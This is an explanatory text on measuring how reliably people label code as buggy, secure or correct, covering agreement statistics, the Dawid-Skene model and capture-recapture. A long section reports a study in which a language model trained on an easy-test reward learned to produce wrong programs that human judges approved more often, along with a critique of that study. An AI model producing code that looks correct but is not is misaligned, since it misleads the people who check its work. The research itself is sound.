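Suppose two annotators both have the error rates above and make errors independently, so that when one misses a bug, the other is no more likely to miss it. Of the 100 buggy programs, both flag 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both pass 9. Of the 900 sound programs, both pass 729 and both flag 9. They agree on 796 of the 1,000, or 79.6 per cent. Each flags 16 per cent of the programs and passes 84 per cent, so P_e is 0.16² + 0.84², or 0.731, and kappa is (0.796 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or 0.24.

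Now give the same two people a set in which half the programs are buggy. They agree on 58 per cent of the buggy programs and 82 per cent of the sound ones, which averages to 70 per cent. Each flags 40 per cent, P_e falls to 0.52, and kappa is 0.375. Agreement has dropped by almost ten points and kappa has risen by half, although neither person reads any better or worse than before. For two annotators with equal error rates and independent errors, the formula reduces to

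kappa = p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

where p is the prevalence and q is the share of programs that each annotator flags. At a prevalence of 1 per cent it gives 0.04.

### High agreement, modest kappa, and the reverse

Nong and colleagues had this problem when they checked their own survey of vulnerability data. Screening of their records had raised 33 queries about values they had assigned, and three of them independently ruled on each one. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 96 per cent of the queries on average, yet the three kappas were 0.47, 0.65 and 0.65. The published counts show that the pair with the lowest kappa each rejected two of the 33 values but had only one rejection in common. They agreed on 31 queries (94 per cent), but chance alone would give 89 per cent. The other two pairs each disagreed on one query instead of two, and that difference of one verdict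 was enough to raise kappa from 0.47 to 0.65. Nong and colleagues caution that the 96 per cent describes agreement on the queries and doesn't show that a newcomer would code the same papers the same way.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet their kappa was zero. Kappa is zero when one rater gives every item the same score, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. Gwet's AC1, the paper's preferred statistic, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2q(1 − q) for two labels, which shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. For the two annotators above, AC1 is 0.72 at 10 per cent prevalence and 0.42 at 50 per cent. AC1 therefore still depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction to kappa, and 0.72 is generous for two people who each miss 30 per cent of the bugs.

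*Code as a Weapon* (2026) labels requests for malicious code. In four of its collections, nearly every request had the same consensus label, so the paper marks kappa as uninformative for those collections and reports average raw agreement beside it. However, raw agreement on such a collection can't show whether the judges would have recognised the rare label. A full table of counts is more useful than any single coefficient because readers can compute whichever measure they need from it.

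*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publishes those counts. It compares a language model's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 600 items, with questions such as whether a static analyser's warning was a false alarm and whether a newly written analysis rule captured the right fault. The model and the majority agreed on 92.7 per cent of items, a lower rate than Nong and colleagues' reviewers, but the answers were split nearly evenly, so chance agreement was 50.6 per cent and kappa was 0.85. That kappa is partly a result of pooling six groups of questions whose rates of positive answers ran from about 23 to 78 per cent, which brings the overall rate closer to one half and lowers chance agreement. The kappas for the separate groups average 0.82, and only one is above the pooled figure.

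Chance agreement can also be close to zero. In *VICBench*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) had two annotators identify the commit that first introduced each of 100 known vulnerabilities, choosing from histories with a median length of 1,690 commits. The annotators agreed on 71, and chance agreement was 1.15 per cent, so kappa was 0.707, almost the same as the raw agreement. Lu and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But one annotator was an author of the paper and the other was an AI agent, and the chance figure assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any commit in the history. Both annotators traced the repaired lines backwards, which leaves far fewer candidates. If each case had five plausible commits, chance agreement would be 20 per cent and kappa would be 0.64. It is not meaningful to rank a kappa of 0.7 on this task against a kappa of 0.65 on a yes-or-no question with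 very few "no" answers, because the two situations are so different.

### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three or more, one can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which scores each item by the share of annotator pairs who agree. If four of five annotators say "buggy", six of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. The average of these scores replaces P_o, and P_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of each label. Different people can label different items, but every item must have the same number of labels. *Code as a Weapon* therefore calculated Fleiss' kappa only on the 6,552 requests for which all five judges had returned a valid answer.

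Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between labels given to the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across items. An item with two labels and an item with five can both contribute, so researchers can keep programs that an annotator skipped. Some versions of alpha handle graded answers, such as a severity score from 1 to 5, where confusing 4 with 5 should count for less than confusing 1 with 5. For the two annotators in the 10 per cent example, alpha is 0.24, the same as kappa, and it has the same weakness. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive details from text, calculated alpha separately for passages that should nearly always be removed and passages that should nearly always be kept. D_e falls sharply in each group,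 so alpha is low even when raw agreement is high. The same would happen if researchers split a code dataset into buggy and sound programs and calculated alpha for each group.

### Patch correctness, judged by authors and by outsiders

Coefficients like these often serve as the only evidence that a set of labels is good. A study of automatic program repair allows a closer look, because it has labels for the same code from three sources. Repair tools generate patches, small changes meant to fix a bug, and keep those that pass the program's tests. As weak tests let faulty patches through, researchers who build such tools often read the patches themselves and announce how many are correct. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked whether one should believe them. (This is a different Le from the author of the work on labelling files.)

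One study used 189 patches that eight tools had generated for 13 real Java projects, and for which three groups of tool builders had published labels. The researchers recruited 35 professional developers, with an average of 3.5 years' experience, and divided them into seven groups of five so that five people labelled every patch. Each developer saw the generated patch, the patch written by the project's own developers, the source files and the failing tests. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the two patches were semantically equivalent, meaning that they make the program behave in the same way. Each developer had about 27 patches and agreed to spend up to an hour, or at most a little over two minutes per patch.

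All five developers gave the same answer for 118 patches (62 per cent), or for 155 if "I don't know" answers are ignored. A majority chose the same label for 187. The average pairwise kappa, which treats "I don't know" as a third label, was 0.691. Alpha, calculated without those answers, was 0.734. Le and colleagues compare the results with a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". They also mention a stricter scale from text retrieval, on which 0.67 to 0.8 is "fair".

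The tool builders' labels matched the developers' on 105 of the 118 unanimous patches (89.0 per cent) and on 166 of the 187 majority ones (88.8 per cent). The 187 break down as follows:

| Developers' majority | Authors: incorrect | Authors: correct | Authors: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 10 | 9 | 152 |
| Correct | 2 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

The authors showed little sign of bias in how often they disagreed with the developers. They passed 6.6 per cent of the patches the developers judged incorrect and rejected 5.7 per cent of those judged correct. These rates correspond to ten patches and two, because there were over four times as many incorrect patches as correct ones. The authors may still have been somewhat lenient, since on the unanimous patches they passed six that the developers rejected and rejected none that the developers passed, with seven more left unknown.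 The breakdown also doesn't separate the authors' own tools from their competitors', so it can't show whether they favoured their own work.

The low share of correct patches matters to readers of papers on repair tools, because the headline result in those papers is the number of correct patches. The authors labelled 43 patches correct, and the developers, by majority, rejected ten of them (23 per cent). If the developers were right, nearly a quarter of the "correct" labels were wrong, even though the two sets of labels matched for 89 per cent of patches overall.

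Le and colleagues built their reference answers from developers' majority votes and used agreement as a proxy for quality, so the design can't rule out mistakes that most of the developers shared. They also used two programs, DiffTGen and Randoop, to generate new tests and find inputs on which the generated and human patches behave differently. Together, the programs exposed 51 patches as incorrect, all of which the developers' majority had rejected. The authors had labelled one of these patches correct and three unknown. This supports the developers' "incorrect" labels but gives no evidence about the patches they accepted.

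The tests alone labelled patches poorly. DiffTGen exposed only 27 incorrect patches, and treating all the others as correct gave a kappa of 0.075 against the developers' majority labels. Its rejections were still very useful, because the majority agreed with every one of them. Kappa combines misses and false alarms into one number, so it doesn't show that all of DiffTGen's errors were misses.

Le and colleagues also wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority and, without saying why, asked them to look at the patch again. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. Of the three who kept their answer, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. Most of these dissents seem to have been slips, though eight people is a small sample, and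 being asked to look again at one particular patch is something of a hint that the first answer was wrong.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators can agree perfectly and still miss every bug, for example by labeling everything "safe". Few real annotators are that careless, but they often miss the same bugs because some bugs are hard for everyone. In Le and colleagues' study, developers spent longer on patches they disagreed about, and on patches where their majority label differed from the tool builders' label. Difficulty seems to depend partly on the patch, and if so, annotators' errors are not independent.

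Bugs that no annotator can see can greatly increase the share that all annotators miss. If three annotators each miss 30 per cent of bugs independently, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If 20 per cent of the bugs are invisible to everyone and each annotator's overall miss rate is still 30 per cent, each misses 12.5 per cent of the visible bugs. If those misses are independent, the share that all three miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent, and adding more annotators cannot bring it below 20 per cent.

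Agreement is higher when annotators' errors are correlated. In the set of 1,000 programs, two such annotators agree on 82.5 per cent of the buggy programs, compared with 58 per cent when their errors are independent. Overall agreement rises from 79.6 to 82 per cent, and kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Somebody choosing between two teams by kappa would pick the one with correlated errors, which leaves seven times as many bugs unfound after three readings.

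Annotators can all miss the same bugs because they had the same training, used the same checklist, or were shown the same incomplete material. If none of them sees a function's callers, for example, adding more annotators can't make up for the missing evidence.

When some bugs are known, for instance because someone seeded them, one can test directly whether annotators tend to miss the same ones. If two annotators each miss 30 of 100 seeded bugs, and their misses are independent, they should have about 9 misses in common. In the example with invisible bugs, they have about 21. The test can only detect blind spots that include some of the seeded bugs.

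### Estimating error rates without a reference answer

Majority voting is the usual way to combine several labels into one, but it counts careful and careless annotators equally. The Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each annotator is from the labels alone and weights them accordingly. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from several recorded ones. In the model, each item has a hidden true label, and each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of giving each label for each true label. With only two labels, the matrix reduces to sensitivity and specificity, the form used in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022).

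The true labels would be easy to estimate if one knew the error rates, and the error rates would be easy to estimate if one knew the true labels. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation, goes back and forth between the two:

1. Give each program a starting probability of being buggy, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers. The average over all programs is the estimated prevalence. An annotator's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities over the programs that the annotator flagged, divided by the sum over all programs that the annotator read. Specificity comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of being sound and the programs passed.
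3. Recalculate each program's probability from the new error rates. Start with the prevalence and multiply by each annotator's sensitivity if they flagged the program, or by one minus it if they passed it. Then start with one minus the prevalence and multiply by one minus specificity for each flag and by specificity for each pass. The first product divided by the sum of both is the probability that the program is buggy.
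4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If 10 per cent of programs are buggy and three annotators each have 70 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, a program flagged by two of them has a 64 per cent probability of being buggy. The probability is 8 per cent with one flag and 97 per cent with three. The model improves on majority voting when annotators have different error rates. Suppose one annotator has 70 per cent sensitivity and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of safe programs, while the other two each catch half the bugs and wrongly flag 20 per cent of safe programs. If only the first flags a program, the majority label is "safe", but the probability of a bug is 75 per cent. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when annotators have different systematic biases.

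Annotators' error rates can be estimated from labels that nobody has checked. Three annotators can label a program in eight ways, from three passes to three flags. The frequencies of these eight patterns add up to one, so there are seven free numbers, enough to match the model's seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two annotators produce only three free numbers, too few for five unknowns. Even with three annotators, the data fit equally well if "buggy" and "safe" are swapped and everybody is worse than chance, so one must assume that most annotators are better than chance. The procedure can also stop at a local optimum. Later methods have stronger guarantees, but they rely on how triples of annotators label the same items, and *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) warns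 that estimating those patterns takes a lot of data and may fail when each annotator labels few items.

A small number of checked answers helps. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to just two annotators, both language models that classified code comments. It started the procedure from 400 human labels and weighted it toward solutions in which the annotators are usually right. With only two annotators, the results must depend heavily on those labels and that weighting.

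The model's key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no information about another's. Bugs that no annotator can see violate this assumption. In the earlier example, three annotators each miss 30 per cent of bugs, including the 20 per cent that none of them can see. Given unlimited data, the model would estimate each annotator's sensitivity at about 87 per cent and the prevalence of bugs at about 8 per cent, when the true figures are 70 and 10. It would count the invisible bugs as sound programs, because sound programs also usually get three passes. An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gives each item its own difficulty. The chance of a correct label is then 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the annotator's ability and b is how easy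 the item is. This can help with bugs that divide the annotators, but it can't reveal a bug that all of them miss, because an easy, sound program would produce the same labels.

### Counting the bugs nobody reported

If two annotators list the bugs they find instead of giving each program a single label, researchers can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many bugs both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

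The overlap between two annotators' lists of bugs can be used to estimate how many bugs both missed. Suppose one annotator finds 12 bugs in a program, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second annotator found half of the first one's bugs. If the second annotator also found half of all the bugs, then 10 is half the total, and the program has 20. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so 4 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs each annotator found and m is the number both found.

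In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the use of capture-recapture in software to Mills. He planted artificial bugs before testing and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs were left. If testers find 8 of 10 planted bugs and 12 real ones, the estimate is 15 real bugs in total. The estimate is too low if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones. Basin replaced the planted bugs with a second tester, whose finds serve as the second catch.

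The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 30 bugs, and each annotator finds 80 per cent of the 10 easy ones and 20 per cent of the 20 hard ones, or 12 bugs on average. Their lists would have about 7.2 bugs in common, mostly easy ones, so the estimated total would be 144 / 7.2, or 20. The annotators would have found about 17 bugs between them and would conclude that three were left, when the true number was 13. The easy bugs make the overlap large, so the search looks nearly complete. Bugs that neither annotator can find don't affect the estimate at all.

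False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If three of the first annotator's 12 reports in the earlier example were false and the second annotator hadn't repeated them, removing them would lower the estimate from 20 to 15. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same bug, and each wrong match changes m.

Statisticians have developed versions that don't assume all bugs are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues compared models in which bugs differ in difficulty, inspectors differ in skill, both differ, or neither does. The jackknife, a widely used method for bugs of unequal difficulty, estimates the total number of bugs using the number that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, it multiplies that number by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the number of different bugs found. If four inspectors find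 16 different bugs, 8 of them each reported by only one inspector, the estimate is 16 + ¾ × 8, or 22.

Briand and colleagues compared the models using records from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals had read requirements documents. Some of the documents were written for teaching, such as a 17-page specification of a cash machine with 29 known defects. The defects had arisen naturally, and the researchers could compare each estimate with the known number. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. With four or more, the researchers recommended the jackknife. The documents were in plain English, though, and the results might differ for code.

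*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates, which the researchers improved by sorting the defects into groups and applying a correction factor based on experience. According to Briand and colleagues, the readers in that study were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. Runeson and Wohlin then tried an experience-based method on C code, and *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (1998) reports significantly better estimates. Such a correction needs records of past inspections where the true number of bugs eventually became known, and a team labelling unfamiliar code seldom has them.

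Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that reports of use in practice were still lacking. Labelling projects often have two or three annotators per program, fewer than the four at which Briand and colleagues found the estimates usable. With so few, the estimated number of remaining bugs is best read as a probable minimum, and only after the false alarms have been removed.

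## Judging whether short programs are correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often programmers mislabelled short programs from a language model, before and after the model was trained with a reward for something close to human approval. They mislabelled 31.3 per cent of the original model's programs and 45.7 per cent of the retrained model's.

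### The experiment

The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic exercises. In one problem, people queue for a 25-rouble cinema ticket, each holding one note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The program reads the notes in order and decides whether a clerk who starts with an empty till can give everyone the right change. Each APPS problem comes with tests, 34 on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem and as wrong otherwise, so the labels have the usual weaknesses of test suites, such as missing some bugs.

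Wen and colleagues hired 20 annotators, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, all with Python experience. Each judged ten programs as practice. The researchers then dropped anyone whose answers read like ChatGPT's or who was very careless, such as someone who wrote a test in the wrong input format and blamed the program when it failed. Ten annotators remained, so the error rates come from a screened group.

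For each of 250 problems, the annotators judged one program from each model. Nobody judged the same problem twice or knew which model had written a program. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own test cases and run the code on them. The researchers disabled copying on the web page so that annotators couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

Annotators chose one of five ratings, from certain that the code was wrong to certain that it was correct, with "unsure" in the middle. The researchers counted the two ratings above "unsure" as approval and the other three as rejection. Annotators who were certain earned 9 dollars if they were right and 1 dollar if they were wrong. Those who were 75 per cent confident earned 4 dollars if right and 2 if wrong, and those who chose "unsure" always earned 2.

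These payments discourage "unsure" answers, as Wen and colleagues intended, but they also reward overstated confidence. An annotator who has probability p of being right earns an average of 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars by claiming certainty, and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75 per cent confidence. Certainty pays more whenever p is above one in six. Even a guess between "correct" and "wrong" is right half the time, so an annotator who cared only about money would always claim to be certain. This mostly affects the confidence ratings, which Wen and colleagues warn against reading as true probabilities.

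### A stand-in for human approval

The 7-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions. Training an ordinary reward model would have required more human verdicts on code than existed, so Wen and colleagues instead ran a pilot study to see how their annotators worked. The annotators relied heavily on simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers.

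The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They considered a test simpler if more of the original model's programs passed it.

This stand-in matched the annotators' verdicts almost as well as the annotators matched one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. The annotators' approval therefore followed two easy tests more closely than it followed correctness.

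### More approval, about the same correctness

Annotators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the retrained model's programs than of the original model's, although the share that were correct barely rose. On problems that both models got wrong, they approved 29.6 per cent of the original model's programs and 47.9 per cent of the retrained model's. Wen and colleagues call this share the false positive rate because they count approval as the positive answer. If "buggy" is the positive answer, it is the miss rate, and sensitivity, the share of incorrect programs that annotators rejected, fell from 70.4 to 52.1 per cent.

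Nearly all the additional errors were misses, meaning buggy programs that annotators approved. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. Assuming the share of correct programs stayed the same, errors would have risen by more than approvals if annotators had started rejecting more correct programs, and by less if they had started rejecting fewer. The two increases were almost equal, so annotators must have treated correct programs about as they did before.

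As a check, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model on the full set of tests, and annotators judged its programs on 160 of the problems. This version solved more problems, and annotators' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. The weak reward seems to have caused most of the harm, since further training with a good reward did not have the same effect.

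However, a good reward may not make a model's work easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only on whether its step-by-step solutions were correct made the solutions difficult for people to evaluate.

### How the wrong programs got through

Wen and colleagues compared the labels with the annotators' written explanations and tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an annotator wrote. The retrained model's wrong programs could pass all of an annotator's three to five tests while failing most of the benchmark's. On one problem, the retrained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the annotators judged only the retrained model's program correct. The training had never used the annotators' tests, so what the model learned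 from one set of easy inputs carried over to another.

The retrained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and a higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a program's conditions and loops. On the same problem, the original model put its main check in a separate function, where annotators could easily find the mistake. The retrained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. Annotators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the program passed.

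The third change was in the mistakes that annotators knew to look for. They often began by searching for lines that fail in extreme cases. In the cinema problem, the original model's program reads the notes of the previous two customers, who don't exist for the first person in the queue. Annotators could tell from such a line that the program was wrong. The retrained model's program is also wrong, but it first checks that there are enough earlier customers, and it passed all five tests that an annotator wrote for it.

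These explanations come largely from selected examples. Wen and colleagues did count helper functions and branches across the wrong programs, but they didn't vary readability separately from the other changes, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

Annotators spent an average of 558 seconds on the retrained model's programs and 540 on the original model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the retrained model's programs, with more variety, so lack of effort doesn't explain the extra errors. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so many judgements probably ended because time ran out. A longer limit might have lowered the error rate for both models.

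### How much the result can support

Ten annotators are a small sample. Wen and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the average change per annotator differed from zero, and got a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. There is better evidence that error rates rose than for how much they rose, because they rose for nine of the ten annotators. If each annotator had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would have changed in the same direction only about 2 per cent of the time. The miss rates come from roughly 100 problems that both models got wrong, so each has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points.

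The setting was also narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model makes mistakes that a larger model might not, and a larger model's remaining mistakes could be harder to spot. Benchmark problems come with a fairly exact specification, which makes them easier to judge than much everyday code, but they can depend on an algorithm that the annotator doesn't know. Passing two easy tests is also a cruder target than the prediction of a reward model trained on real verdicts.

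Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training setup may have produced much of the effect. Their main evidence comes from the original paper's other experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, training could make the model's answers more convincing but couldn't teach it to answer correctly.

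Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. So the cuts can't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the two reward models used for the stories and did not repeat any of the human judgements.

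The programming experiment has only some of these problems. Its reward came from running the code, not from a reward model that lacked information. But the training cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions (35 per cent in the critics' summary) and limited each program to 384 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have written denser code to stay within the limit. If so, the tangled programs were partly due to the limit, rather than entirely to the reward for passing easy tests.

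The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply on the same page, the original authors argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that their experiment still illustrates unintended deception. The model trained on the full set of tests is also evidence against the length limit being the main cause, if it worked under the same limit.

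The dispute over why the model wrote such code doesn't change how people judged it. Ten screened programmers who could run the programs accepted nearly half of the retrained model's wrong ones. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the programming experiment with new annotators yet, and doing so would be more useful than arguing further about the training code.

### Other measurements on short code

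Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a larger group of 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. Each assertion was a line of code that raises an error if a condition on the function's result is false. Participants assumed that the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it correctly. They recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones.

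One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list but keeps any repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion called it incorrect, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

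Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming or with Python didn't predict accuracy either. Participants judged a single line about code that they may have trusted, so the error rates may not apply to whole programs. The researchers also chose functions for which a model had written a plausible incorrect assertion, and left out trivial ones.

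In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), 15 programmers each saw five versions of a short function and had to say which one, if any, was correct. Four were faulty versions written by a language model, and the fifth was the correct solution from a benchmark of short Python exercises. Without assistance, the programmers answered correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing among the six possible answers. They could run the code and had 15 minutes, but used only about five and a half on average. Some tested only the versions that already looked right, and others wrote tests that didn't expose the bug.

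*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) asked 17 people to choose a suggested program for each of two tasks and repair it if necessary. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring characters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. Three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One hadn't run it, and the other two had tested it only on the supplied input, where they overlooked the tie. One had also relied on incorrect comments in the program that described ties as being settled alphabetically. None of the eight people whose editor displayed the program's intermediate values made this mistake, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

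| Study | What people judged | Time per item | Reference answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, original model | One solution of at most a few dozen lines | 10 minutes allowed, 9 used | All benchmark tests, 34 on average | 31.3% of all labels; 29.6% of wrong programs accepted |
| Wen and colleagues, retrained model | The same | 10 minutes allowed, 9.3 used | The same | 45.7% of all labels; 47.9% of wrong programs accepted |
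| Kaufman and colleagues | One assertion about a short function | About 2 minutes used | Earlier evaluation, reviewed by three of the authors | 51.0% of incorrect assertions accepted; 26.1% of correct ones rejected |
| *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, no assistance | Five versions of a short function | 15 minutes allowed, 5.5 used | Benchmark solution and tests | 60% failed to pick the correct version |
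| *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, ordinary editor | Several suggestions for one short task | 10 minutes allowed | Researchers' check of the final code | 3 of the 8 who used a suggestion accepted a wrong program |

Participants in the fourth row could go wrong in five ways and a yes-or-no annotator in only one, so the 60 per cent there doesn't mean that they were the worst judges. In the studies by Kaufman and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, people judged one item at a time and accepted between 30 and 51 per cent of the faulty ones. Nobody in these studies had to read more than about a screen of code at a time, so error rates this high can occur even when the code is short.

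### What to fix and report in a new study

Studies need to report the time people used alongside the time limit. An average of nine minutes out of ten suggests that the limit was affecting the answers, while five and a half out of fifteen suggests that people stopped when they felt sure. In the experiment with five versions of a function, time spent had almost no correlation with being right, so more time doesn't automatically bring better labels. Kaufman and colleagues' participants took longer to reject an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds), so a flat fee per item could encourage quick approvals.

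Researchers should also report whether annotators could run the code, see intermediate values or consult a chatbot. Running the code appears to help. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students judged a model's feedback on programs, and many of those who judged it correctly had run the code. Wen and colleagues blocked copy and paste, which makes it harder to use a chatbot, but an annotator could still retype a short program.

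Every test an annotator writes is worth saving, along with its expected result, because the tests can show how each miss happened. If a wrong program passed them all, the annotator never tried an input that exposed the bug. If the program gave a wrong result and the annotator approved it, the annotator expected the wrong result. People made this second kind of mistake in the experiment with five versions, where one function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3.

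Researchers should pay annotators for the kind of answer the study needs. If confidence matters, they can use a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by stating their true confidence. For example, if q is the confidence an annotator gave to the correct answer, the payment could be 9 × (1 − (1 − q)²) dollars. An annotator who is sure and correct then earns 9 dollars, one who is sure and mistaken earns nothing, and one who answers "unsure" (q = 0.5) earns 6.75. Because "unsure" guarantees most of the maximum payment, a study that mainly needs yes-or-no labels might do better to pay a fixed bonus for each correct one. Either way, researchers should report how they counted "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted it as rejecting the program, so an unsure annotator was marked right if the program was wrong and mistaken if it was correct.

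Reports should give misses and false alarms separately, along with the number of annotators and how many the researchers screened out. For a fixed number of judgements, having more annotators judge fewer programs each usually gives a more reliable result, because annotators differ and assigning each one more programs doesn't increase the number of people sampled.

The origin of the code matters just as much. People may mislabel programs from a model trained on human approval more often than programs from students or from a model that only imitates human solutions. The assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' study and the faulty programs in the experiment with five versions came from OpenAI chat models trained with RLHF, and neither study included a version without that training for comparison. Researchers who can obtain both versions should mix their programs at random, hide the source from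 the people labeling them, and report the error rate for each version. Those who can't should at least name the model and report what its developer has disclosed about what its training rewarded.

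## Judging whether small programs are secure

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 developers which of two pieces of code was correct and which was more secure. Three developers judged each pair, and by majority vote they scored 84.9 per cent on correctness and 59.7 per cent on security. Guessing would score 50 per cent, but most of the security score comes from ties, so it isn't a plain accuracy rate.

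### Mostly ties

In each of the 660 correctness pairs, one solution was a human-written reference and the other was a model's attempt that had failed a test. To build the 207 security pairs, the researchers started with Python code in which a static analyser had found vulnerabilities. They had the language model GPT-4o repair each piece, then reran the analyser to check the repair.

The developers could also call the two pieces equal, and each tie earned half a point. They called 73.9 per cent of the security pairs equally secure, so ties supplied about 37 of the 59.7 points. The remaining 22.7 points are correct choices, which leaves 3.4 per cent wrong. The same calculation works for correctness, using the range of uncertain answers that Liu and colleagues publish beside each score:

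| | Right choice | Called equal | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When the developers preferred one piece of code, they were right in 93 per cent of cases for correctness and 87 per cent for security. On security, though, they mostly failed to see any difference. A tie doesn't show how they would have labelled the vulnerable piece by itself, but anyone who overlooked the flaw would have had no reason to prefer the repaired version.

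Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because the analyser supplied the reference answer and such tools raise false alarms. But several language models matched the reference answer on more than 95 per cent of the pairs, so the difference was usually visible in the code, though the style of GPT-4o's repairs may also have helped them. The two sets also contain different programs, so the type of question can't explain the whole gap between the scores.

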